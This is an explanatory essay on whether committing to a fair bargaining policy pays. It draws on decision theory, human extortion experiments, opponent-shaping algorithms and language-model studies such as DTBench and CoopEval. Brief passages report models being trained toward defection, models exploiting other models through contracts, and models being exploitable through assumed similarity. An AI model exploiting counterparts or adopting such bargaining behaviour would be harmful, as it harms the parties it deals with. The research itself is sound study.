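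The strength of this reply depends on how firm the defenses are. Suppose Bob thinks that 20 percent of people accept everything. If the other 80 percent refuse outright, demanding $8 earns him $1.60 on average, so he should not make that demand. If they follow the Fair Policy, it earns him $5.54 on average, and he does better to make it.

Wei Dai doubted that only a small share would give in. He noted that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often, and argued that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better than people at resisting threats. Kokotajlo agreed that systems that defer to people would resist threats about as well as people do, but thought that systems that learn from people could surpass them. He granted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. Kidnapping is still uncommon because governments suppress it. Two AI systems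 with no authority over them can't count on that kind of protection, and each will see a greedy commitment as worthwhile unless it expects the other to refuse.

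## Whether the counterpart can infer the policy without seeing it

Bob may have a good idea of Alice's policy even if he commits without seeing it. He may know how she has bargained before, or he may reason so much like her that he can predict what she will do from his own thinking.

### Learning from past behavior

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the policy the other will follow throughout the game. It updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round and always chooses the action it expects to give the highest long-run payoff. Eventually the players' predictions about the rest of the game become nearly correct, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

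The proof requires the players' initial beliefs to give a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under their true policies. This holds if each player gives the other's true policy any probability above zero, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth". Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Alice refuses every demand for 8 dollars, and a 99 percent chance that she accepts everything. A single refusal makes him certain that she follows the first policy. If he had initially given that policy no chance, Bayes' rule would have kept its probability at zero.

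The Fair Policy takes much longer to learn. One refusal proves that Alice doesn't accept everything, but Bob also needs to know how often she refuses. Demanding 8 dollars earns him an average of 4.92 dollars if she accepts 61.5 percent of the time, and 5.20 if she accepts 65 percent. He would have to make roughly 770 such demands to tell these two rates apart with 95 percent confidence.

Even if Bob learns to predict Alice, that also doesn't guarantee her an even split. Bob demanding 8 and Alice accepting is an equilibrium too, so they can predict each other correctly and repeat this forever. And if Bob always demands 5, he never finds out how she would have responded to a demand for 8.

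DiGiovanni objects that the parties' records may not show what they believe about each other in the current bargain, which is what matters. Alice's past decisions depended on what she then believed about other people's reasoning, and she has probably changed her mind since. The stakes may have been much lower then, or authorities may have been present to keep order. DiGiovanni quotes Pearce's remark that some situations, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, have no precedent, and that new technology or legislation can make old precedents useless.

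Suppose Alice has refused forty unfair demands in a row, all in deals worth ten dollars, and she and Bob are now dividing ten billion. She may refuse unfair demands at any stakes, or only when little money is at stake. Both explanations fit all forty refusals, so the record doesn't favor either. If Bob started out thinking them equally likely, he still sees a 50 percent chance that she will accept a demand for 8 billion. That is below the 62.5 percent that would justify the demand, so he asks for half. If he started out 70 percent sure that she refuses only when little is at stake, he demands 8 billion. He has read the evidence correctly in both cases. A record of refusals in increasingly large deals would help him more, but Alice could have built one only if such deals had come up.

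### Treating a choice as shared

Bob might not need a record if he and Alice reason the same way. How much this helps depends on what each of them thinks a choice can influence, and decision theories differ on this. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the action indicates about the rest of the world. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents a version of logical decision theory, which the player who faced the $9 rock followed. This version treats a decision as the output of a fixed function, so an agent's choice also settles what anyone computing the same function will do.

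The standard illustration is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* uses a version in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A follower of causal decision theory defects, because defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does, and its choice cannot affect the copy's. A follower of evidential decision theory cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A logical decision theorist also cooperates, reasoning that it is in effect choosing for both.

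The same reasoning gives a fair split in the symmetrical ultimatum game, where Alice and Bob each name an amount and get it only if the two amounts add up to 10 dollars or less. But if Bob reasons exactly as Alice does, he will match her policy, which is different from best-responding to it.

| Alice names | Bob, if he matches her | Alice gets | Bob, if he best-responds | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
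| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Matching and best-responding coincide only when Alice names 5. If she expects Bob to match her, 5 is the most she can get, but if she expects him to best-respond, she should name 9. The two assumptions imply opposite answers about whether she should ask for more than 5, so she can't use both to defend the Fair Policy.

In the original ten-dollar game, Bob makes the demand and Alice answers it, so the policy they share must cover both roles. "Demand 5 and refuse 8" would give each of them 5. "Demand 8 and accept everything" would also avoid conflict, but it would leave Alice with 2. Alice and Bob avoid conflict here by reasoning alike, but they reach a fair split only if something in their shared reasoning favors it.

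Even an imperfect resemblance can discourage greed. In the symmetrical game, suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *m* that Alice will name whatever he names, and that otherwise she will name 2 with 90 percent probability and 5 with 10 percent. Naming 5 gets him 5 dollars for certain. Naming 8 gets him an average of 0.9 × 8 × (1 − *m*) dollars, which is less than 5 once *m* is above about 31 percent. So even if Bob expects most people to give in, he will still ask for half if he thinks Alice is moderately likely to be reasoning as he does.

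### Why agents with the same theory may make different demands

Defenders of the Fair Policy need more than this to show that it solves the whole problem. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, when agents must commit before communicating, practically all of those capable of high-stakes bargaining would have to share a decision procedure. They would also have to see their own choice of the Fair Policy as bringing about the same choice in their counterparts. DiGiovanni finds this implausible.

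A decision procedure is the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice, and a decision theory is only one part of it. Two agents can use the same theory but model the problem differently, attend to different evidence, or take different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. Alice may see the bargain as one between two similar reasoners and name 5, while Bob may see it as another encounter with someone who will probably give in and name 8. Under logical decision theory, each must consider whose reasoning resembles their own, and they reach different answers.

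DiGiovanni accepts that very capable agents would converge on the best procedure for many kinds of problems, as they presumably would in arithmetic, but points out that AI systems may have to bargain over high stakes long before they are arbitrarily capable. Bargaining may also have no single best procedure, because how well a procedure works depends on the other bargainers. If 80 percent of the agents a system meets yield to a demand for 8 dollars and the rest refuse, the demand earns 6.40 dollars on average, so the system will learn to keep making it. If only 30 percent yield, the demand earns 2.40 dollars on average, and the system will learn to ask for 5 instead. Two systems could each be excellent at bargaining in the population that shaped them and still clash when they meet.

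DiGiovanni added in *Taboo "equilibrium"* that even agents with identical procedures may reach different conclusions if they hold different evidence. For example, one copy of a program may have watched ten people give in while another watched ten people refuse. Updateless copies could avoid a clash, but only by ignoring evidence that is useful against everyone else.

In the comments on the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni adds that an agent may have a reason to break the link. If Bob can make his decision independent of Alice's, and is confident enough that she will concede, he gains by doing so and demanding more. A logical decision theorist would answer that if Alice reasons as Bob does, she will break the link at the same moment and for the same reason, and both will get nothing. This answer is good for exact copies but much weaker if the two already differ a little, since Bob may have noticed an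 opportunity that Alice has missed.

DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may instead fall into several clusters, each with its own way of reasoning. Agents could then predict members of their own cluster from similarity alone, but not outsiders. If there were three equally large clusters and Bob didn't know which one Alice belonged to, she would have a 33 percent chance of sharing his. In the earlier example, that is just enough to keep him from naming 8. With four clusters, the chance falls to 25 percent, and he names 8.

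A bargainer can lose out by mistaking an outsider for a member of its own cluster. A commenter on *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* warned in August 2025 that other models may exploit a language model that cooperates because it expects them to reason as it does. The commenter saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

### Whether agents would bind themselves to the same policy

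Agents might come to behave alike even if they began with different theories, because those that followed the wrong one would keep losing. Advocates of logical decision theory often make this case with Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since the prediction has already been made, and usually leaves with $1,000. Those who take only the closed box leave with $1 million. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality did not produce the best outcomes.

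DiGiovanni is sympathetic to one-boxing but doubts that it gives one-boxers a lasting advantage. A CDT agent that foresees a Newcomb problem can commit in advance to taking one box, and the commitment then causes the favorable prediction. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a CDT agent that can rewrite its decision procedure at time *t* would choose to act from then on in whatever way would have had the best causal consequences as judged at *t*. It would therefore take account of anyone who examines it later. But if Alice fixed her policy yesterday and Bob rewrites himself today, his new procedure treats her policy as a given, however closely her reasoning resembles his.

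The commenter interstice pressed DiGiovanni on this in the discussion of the 2023 essay, using the coin bet described earlier with a larger prize. Interstice argued that since paying is the better plan before the toss, followers of CDT would either bind themselves to pay in situations of this kind, as logical decision theory advises, or end up with fewer resources than agents that do. Interstice also found the essay inconsistent, because if followers of CDT avoid being outcompeted by committing to act like logical decision theorists, they should avoid the bargaining problems too.

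DiGiovanni replied that such commitments help because other people observe them and respond, which gives an agent no reason to behave the same way where nobody could have responded. Someone who finds that they owe $100, and never had a chance to commit, loses money by paying, so selection should work against paying. The relevant case for bargaining is an agent that makes a fair demand even though the other side won't see it before committing and the agent expects a greedier demand to earn more. DiGiovanni doubts that selection favors fairness there, at least strongly enough to make nearly everyone fair. As for the inconsistency, even a committed logical decision theorist has no particular reason to think that all its counterparts will choose the Fair Policy because it does.

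Interstice then gave a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on any link between the two sides' reasoning. Bob might conclude, from experience or reflection, that most agents will accept only a roughly fair split. This seems to be the best of the replies. Like Kokotajlo's point about widespread defenses against exploitation, it doesn't require Bob to know anything about Alice in particular. DiGiovanni answered that one could equally suspect some agents of having committed to high demands, which makes strict insistence on fairness risky as well. That is true, but it concerns what Alice should do, whereas interstice was explaining why Bob might not be greedy.

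If interstice is right, Bob is best-responding to the average policy of people like Alice, so her own policy hardly affects his choice. If he thinks of her as one of a thousand possible counterparts, a change in her policy moves the average by a tenth of a percentage point. She may get an even split because everyone else is firm, but she would have got it without committing to anything.

### What language models think about decision theory

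Researchers have started to measure which decision theories AI systems favor. The main test is DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about what the theories imply and 130 about the model's own attitudes. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts that Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models that reasoned better about decision theory, and more capable models generally, were more likely to choose one box in Newcomb's problem. The post then tested models current in early 2026 and found that they all chose one box.

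This is convergence on a theory, which resembles the convergence that DiGiovanni doubts but is different from it. Even a model and its own copy can act differently. The Kimi experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against other instances of itself. Copies with the same prompt have the same probability *p* of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw, so they choose alike with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is only one half when *p* = 0.5.

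The training relied on these differences. It scored each response by how many points its choice would earn on average against the others in a group of 16, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In a large group where a share *p* cooperates, a cooperator earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 and a defector earns 2*p*. A defector always earns 1 point more, so training makes defection more common, even though the group's average score, *p*, falls to zero as cooperation disappears.

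After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 of 100 samples. The experiment used a very simple setting designed to produce the effect with few resources, and ordinary training may push much less strongly toward CDT. Still, the experiment shows that the games a model learns from can change the theory it endorses, as one would expect if different populations select for different ways of reasoning.

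Commenters on the experiment disagreed about whether anything would push models back. One argued that AI companies have a strong commercial interest in systems that coordinate well. Another replied that a CDT agent that had rewritten itself would satisfy that interest without adopting any other theory's view of agents it cannot affect. A third pointed out that if groups of models compete, the groups whose members cooperate will score higher and may spread, which would favor EDT.

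DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda cites Cooper and colleagues for the view that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An agent that uses its current theory to judge possible changes to it may never reach the same theory as another agent, as CDT illustrates. The agenda therefore raises the possibility that the attitudes of early AI systems, and of the people who build them, will shape how later systems bargain even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

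## How people and AI systems respond to a committed party

Experiments can show how often people and AI systems give the best response to a fixed policy, and what makes them more likely to do so. In most of the relevant ones, the committed party is greedy, so the best response is to give in. Alice instead commits to a fair split and hopes that Bob will lower his demand, but the experiments still apply to her case because they test whether the other side does what earns it the most.

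### Fixed demands and first movers

In the ultimatum game, the proposer can't change the demand once the responder hears it, so the responder's best response is to accept anything above zero. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered about 40 percent of the money on average. Responders rejected about 16 percent of offers, most of which were close to fair. Colin Camerer's 2003 survey, *Behavioral Game Theory*, puts the rejection rate at about half for offers of 20 percent or less. At that rate, a proposer who demands 8 of 10 dollars earns about 4 dollars on average and would do better to ask for 5.

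Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, point out that demands above 80 percent are rejected too often to be worth making. Yet a noticeable share of proposers still make them in later rounds, when they have presumably learned how responders behave. Like Bob, these proposers face people who tend to refuse unfair demands, but they know this only from experience and have not seen anyone's policy.

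People also resist a first mover who takes a large share of a market. In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), Huck, Müller and Normann had one participant choose a firm's output and showed that choice to a second participant, who then chose theirs. The price was 30 minus the total output, and each unit cost 6 to produce. In theory, the leader produces 12 units and the follower 6. With new partners each round, leaders instead produced about 10 and followers about 8, although the best response to 10 is 7.

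Such a follower produces 8 units instead of 7, which lowers the follower's profit from 49 to 48 and the leader's from 70 to 60. Many people will apparently give up 1 to take 10 from someone they think is greedy. The Fair Policy gives Bob a similar way to punish Alice if he resents her rule, because demanding 8 costs him 8 cents on average and her $3.77.

### Bargainers who pose as committed

When some bargainers cannot back down, others may pretend that they can't either. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this in 2015 by mixing people with computer players that never lowered their demands. As Heggedal and colleagues describe the experiment, two players each made a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. People made high demands more often when there were such computer players to imitate.

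Heggedal and colleagues let players change their demands as they bargained. Their 392 participants, recruited from universities in Norway and Denmark, played 2,180 games in which the two sides took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round. In some treatments, each person had a 25 percent chance of facing a robot that demanded 70 percent and never accepted less. Participants knew the robots' policy and how common they were, but not whether a particular opponent was one. In some treatments, either player could also walk away, which gave each of them a third of the current sum, slightly more than the 30 percent they would get by accepting a robot's demand.

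When robots were present and players could not walk away, 45 percent of people opened by demanding exactly 70 percent, as a robot would. When players could walk away, only 13 percent made that demand. Without robots, 10 to 11 percent of people opened with a demand above two thirds, whether or not their opponents could walk away. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that about a third of people had been imitating the robots, and that another 10 to 13 percent were stubborn themselves. The stubborn demands remained common in later games, even though opponents routinely rejected them.

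These figures give a rough estimate of *q*, the share of would-be greedy bargainers who best-respond to a refusal. The option to walk away reduced the rate of demands for 70 percent from 45 percent to 13 percent, which suggests that about 71 percent of the people who would have made them gave way. For a greedy demand of 7 dollars, refusing pays Alice more only if *q* is above 60 percent, so this estimate would narrowly justify refusing.

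But the participants could see that refusing a 70 percent demand was in the other player's own interest, since walking away paid 33 percent and accepting paid 30, so they didn't have to trust a commitment. Alice would get nothing by refusing 3 dollars, so Bob has more reason to doubt that she would refuse. A real commitment is also harder to recognize when many people fake one. In the treatment with robots and no way to walk away, a player who heard an opening demand of 70 percent was facing a robot only about 43 percent of the time (0.25 out of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45).

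Shame did little to discourage players from imitating the robots. In an additional treatment, players learned after each game whether their opponent had been a robot or a person, and the share demanding 70 percent changed by less than one percentage point.

Some responders also walked away from offers of more than a third of the sum. Responders left immediately in 16 to 18 percent of games between people. The demands they rejected this way averaged 61 percent without robots and 65 percent with them, so the typical responder who left gave up a few percent of the sum to avoid an unequal split. The option to walk away cut the average delay with robots from 1.6 rounds to 0.3, but these departures wasted about as much money as the faster agreements saved.

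### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A player who meets the same opponent many times has a better chance of learning that opponent's fixed policy. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that most of these experiments use, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can use certain rules, some of them extortionate, to fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

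One such rule defects in the first round and in any round after the opponent defects. In a round after the opponent cooperates, it cooperates with probability 69.2 percent if it also cooperated in the previous round, and 53.8 percent if it defected. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates about 64 percent of the time, and the extortioner averages 3.73 points per round to the opponent's 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. The opponent's best response is therefore to cooperate every time, even though the extortioner then takes three quarters of what the two gain together above mutual defection.

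Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would best-respond to a committed opponent. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know that they were playing a program, what its rule was or how long the game would last. Always cooperating was the best response to all four.

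The students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortioners, compared with 67.7 percent against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, fewer than 14 percent of those facing an extortioner always cooperated, and a third never did. Among those facing a generous program, over 63 percent always cooperated and one student in 30 never did.

The money at stake does not explain this difference, because the students cooperated less with the stronger extortioner even though cooperating with it gained them more. Against that program, always cooperating earns a player 0.91 points per round more than always defecting. Against the stronger generous program, the gain is only about 0.77 points, because that program sometimes cooperates even with a defector. More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions.

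The extortionate programs always earned more than the people they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Hilbe and colleagues estimated that a student who cooperated 10 percent less against the stronger extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues later analyzed data from this experiment. They found that a model of people learning to increase their own payoffs could not explain the participants' behavior when fairness and payoff conflicted.

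The students had little time to discover a partly random rule, so this may be weaker evidence against the best-response assumption than it looks. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students in China and the two stronger programs. They told half of the students that their opponent was a computer. Half played 60 rounds and half played 500.

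When the students knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds, they mostly learned to give in. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26, and half of the extortioners beat the 3 points per round that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. When students played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer, the generous program still earned more. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

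Both conditions matter for a commitment like Alice's. People seem more willing to adapt to something they can't influence or shame, and a binding commitment would make her policy more like a machine's. But in the long games against a known computer, people cooperated no more with the generous program (65 percent of rounds) than with the extortioner (68 percent), and the difference could easily be due to chance. If Bob thinks of Alice's policy as a machine, he may learn to respond to it well, but he might respond just as well to a greedy policy.

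People also give in more when the extortioner has power over them. In some experiments, one player can replace a partner who does not cooperate enough.

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied groups in which one member had this power. Of the 29 people who held it, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37 percent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 percent. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per round and their partners 16.1 cents, while powerful players who did not extort averaged 22.1 cents.

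Extortioners do not always become more cooperative when their partners resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played each other for 49 rounds, and some could win a bonus of 10 euros for being more competitive. The extortioners' partners often defected in protest, which lowered their own earnings, but the extortioners were no more cooperative in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They earned less than generous players before the bonus was added, and more afterward. A partner who considered only the points would therefore have misjudged the extortioners' best response.

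### When the extortioner is the one who adapts

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner's rule stays fixed and the other player adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed these roles. They looked for "unbending" rules for the other player. Against such a rule, an extortioner earns less the more unfair its demand is, so its best response is an equal split.

Suppose Alice's rule ensures that her score falls short of 3 points by twice as much as Bob's does. Bob picks an extortionate rule, which ensures that his gain above 1 point is a fixed multiple of hers. Each rule gives one equation relating the two scores, and together the equations determine both.

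| Bob's gain as a multiple of Alice's | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | Almost 3 | Almost 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

If Bob wants as many points as possible, he should lower the multiple until the two scores are almost equal. If he insists on a multiple of 3, Alice gets 1.40, but she could get 1.91 by always cooperating. She loses 0.51 points per round by resisting, and he loses 1.53. Compared with an equal split, she loses 1.60 and he loses only 0.80. This is the same pattern as under the Fair Policy.

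In Kelly (2023), *What game theory can teach us about standing up to bullies*, Fu advises weaker parties to be unbending and compares this to a strike. The comparison also shows the risk, since a strike succeeds only if the employer gives in before the workers run out of money.

Chen and Fu used mathematics and simulation, without human players, and their results depend on who adapts. A player who adapts to a fixed extortioner gives in, while an extortioner who adapts to a fixed player becomes fair. If two extortioners both hold to their rules, neither cooperates first and each gets 1 point. Even an opponent who adapts may not find the best response. Against some unbending rules, a player who improves its policy in small steps can end up always defecting, depending on where it starts. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at different speeds, and found that unbending players could still bring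 about fairness if they kept some of their firmness.

### Learning algorithms that try to shape each other

AI researchers have built the same assumption into learning algorithms. A simple learner adjusts its policy in small steps, each in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other side's policy stayed the same. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*). A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is a simple learner, predicts how its own policy will affect the opponent's next step, and accounts for that effect when choosing its own step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two simple learners tended to defect, whereas two LOLA learners often learned a form of tit-for-tat and cooperated.

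Each LOLA learner assumes the other is a simple learner, so when two of them meet, both are wrong. Letcher and colleagues showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2019) that this can leave both worse off, and called LOLA's behavior "arrogant". In one of their examples, two players choose amounts *x* and *y*. The first player's loss is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*, and the second's is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*. Each benefits from raising its own amount, but both suffer if the total is too high.

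Two simple learners stop when the total is 1, because the loss from raising an amount slightly further would then equal the gain. If they contribute equally, each has a loss of zero. If each is instead a LOLA learner that assumes the other will adjust with a step size of 0.1, it predicts that the other will withdraw 0.2 for every unit it adds, so it underestimates the loss from adding more. Neither makes the predicted withdrawal, and both keep adding until the total reaches 1.25, which leaves each with a loss of about 0.31.

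Letcher and colleagues' remedy was an algorithm that tries less to influence the opponent when doing so conflicts with a more cautious learning rule. A 2022 method, model-free opponent shaping, dropped the assumption that the opponent follows a known formula. It instead learns from experience how opponents change over many games, but it still needs opponents that adapt.

McAvoy and colleagues gave one learner a rule that takes both players' payoffs into account. When the payoffs are far apart, the learner mostly accepts changes to its policy that bring them closer together. When they are about equal, it mostly accepts changes that raise the total. In simulations of a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners, which consider only their own payoffs, ended in mutual cooperation only about 6 percent of the time. When one of them used the new rule, most pairs cooperated. The learner with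 the new rule occasionally cooperates even when both have been defecting, and in time it finds a conditional policy to which cooperation is the best response. The selfish learner then adapts to that policy. This result depends on the opponent adapting, which the simulation guarantees.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became opportunistic and could exploit even advanced commercial models. When they instead used Advantage Alignment, a newer method in the same family as LOLA, the trained models earned higher joint payoffs and were still hard for greedy agents to exploit. This resistance is important because a method that only shapes learners offers no protection against a party whose demand is already fixed.

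### Language models that can see the policy

Another approach is to change the game so that cooperating becomes a best response. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points. On their scale, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

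When the games were played once with no changes, the newer models almost always defected, and the average score was 0.07. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often cooperated. At least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models that defected were best-responding.

The most relevant test for Alice used a mediator, a third party that can act for any player who delegates to it. The mediator's whole plan is public. For example, it might cooperate for the players if all of them delegate and defect if only some do. This works like McAfee's program. The models proposed the plans themselves and voted on which to use, and each model could read the plan before deciding whether to delegate.

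With mediators, the average score rose to 0.70. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action that was better whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, the average with mediators reached 1.00. So the stronger models usually responded well to a fixed policy they could read, and selection for high scores favored models that did.

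The models were much worse at inferring a policy from a record. When they met new partners and saw how those partners had recently behaved, they scored 0.32 on average. Adding information about the partners' earlier partners lowered the score to 0.23. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This is some evidence against expecting Bob to work out Alice's policy from her history, at least if he reasons like these models.

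A shared plan to cooperate benefits everyone in these games, so the models rarely had to accept a smaller share than someone else. Contracts, which let players promise each other payments, came closer to bargaining over shares. They produced the highest average score, 0.80, but the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Full cooperation maximizes the total payoff in these games, so Gemini's extra points must have come from other players.

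In a related experiment, researchers told language models how similar they were to their opponents. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that the models generally cooperated more when the stated similarity was higher, but it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models, so they could easily mistake an outsider for a member of their own cluster.

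Other recent experiments test parts of the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models submitted programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff and some were deceptive. Reading a policy helps Bob only if he can tell what it will do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of models play ten rounds of several games, including a version of Chicken in which a player who holds firm gets 5 if the other yields and 0 if neither does. The models exchange messages before each round, but these are not commitments because they are not binding and need not be true.

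*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put reasoning models in the responder's role in the ultimatum game and offered them every whole amount below half. Like people, most models rejected more offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. The offers were the same, so the models were not simply choosing whatever paid most. The paper suggests that they may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the game in their training data. If so, a model's answer in a famous game may be weak evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar bargain.

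Comparisons between models and people also give mixed results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds models that cooperated more than people in some games and played closer to a Nash equilibrium in others. In auctions for an item of uncertain value, models bid too much, as people often do.

### Higher stakes and more capable agents

People come closer to the best response when more money is at stake. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. They designed the instructions to encourage low offers, which are usually too rare to study. Responders rejected low offers less often as the sums grew, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost none.

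This finding helps a greedy Bob more than it helps Alice, because the people who best-responded were responders who accepted low offers. If Bob expects Alice to behave as they did, he will demand 8. Alice hopes that large sums will make proposers careful too, but they would first have to believe that she will refuse an amount most people would take.

Greater capability could make an AI system either more or less likely to adapt to a committed party. The stronger models in *CoopEval* were better at recognizing when a public plan made cooperation worthwhile, but a more capable system might also be better at seeing what it could lose by adapting. The tests of mediators gave the models no reason to avoid reading the plan.

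The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models' reasoning about such choices more directly. Its evaluations concern safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original policies were. One example is agreeing to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out such arrangements, and whether they neglect to gather relevant information before committing even when they have time. According to the agenda, clear failures are expected in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is uncertain how well evidence from current systems will apply to later ones.

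The main difference between these experiments and Alice's problem is that the researchers usually chose the follower in advance. Hilbe and colleagues fixed the program's rule, so the students could only react to it. In a market experiment, the follower had to wait for the leader. Such experiments measure how people respond as followers, but a capable Bob could try to commit first.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, let people on both sides choose how to play. Many tried to extort a larger share. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that extorting and giving in were best responses to each other. In the other games, trying to extort only made cooperation break down. The ten-dollar game is of the first kind, because Bob demanding 8 and Alice accepting is an equilibrium.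 A greedy Bob therefore has some reason to expect his demand to work.

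## Choosing a policy when a best response is not assured

Alice has to choose a policy before she knows whether Bob will adapt to it. She can compare policies by how well each does on average against the people she might face, or look for one that guarantees her some benefit whatever Bob believes. The two sides may also be able to make a clash less harmful, which would limit the damage from a wrong guess.

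### Averaging over the people Alice might meet

Suppose again that a share *q* of these people best-respond to Alice's actual policy and the rest always demand 8 dollars. Under the Fair Policy, she gets 5 dollars from each best-responder and an average of 1.23 dollars from each of the others, for an overall average of 5*q* + 1.23(1 − *q*). Accepting everything earns her 2 dollars. The Fair Policy is better than accepting everything if *q* is above 0.77/3.77, or about 20 percent, whereas flat refusal requires *q* to be above 40 percent.

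For other demands, too, the threshold is about half as high as it is for flat refusal. If Alice accepts an unfair demand *d* with the limiting probability of 5/*d*, the threshold is exactly half as high, at (10 − *d*)/10, which is the fraction of the money that Bob leaves her. That is 10 percent for a demand of 9 and 40 percent for a demand of 6.

By this calculation, the Fair Policy also beats flat refusal whenever *q* is below 100 percent. Best-responders demand 5 under both policies, but Alice earns something from the rest only under the Fair Policy. The calculation assumes, however, that *q* is the same under both policies. It leaves out people who best-respond to an uncertain belief about Alice, and more of them will risk a high demand if they expect her to be gentle. The last column of the table shows how sure Bob must be that Alice follows that row's policy before he demands 5, if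 he thinks she otherwise accepts everything.

| How often Alice accepts 8 | Share *q* she needs | How sure Bob has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 20% | 97.4% |
| 40% | 29% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 46.9% |
| Never | 40% | 37.5% |

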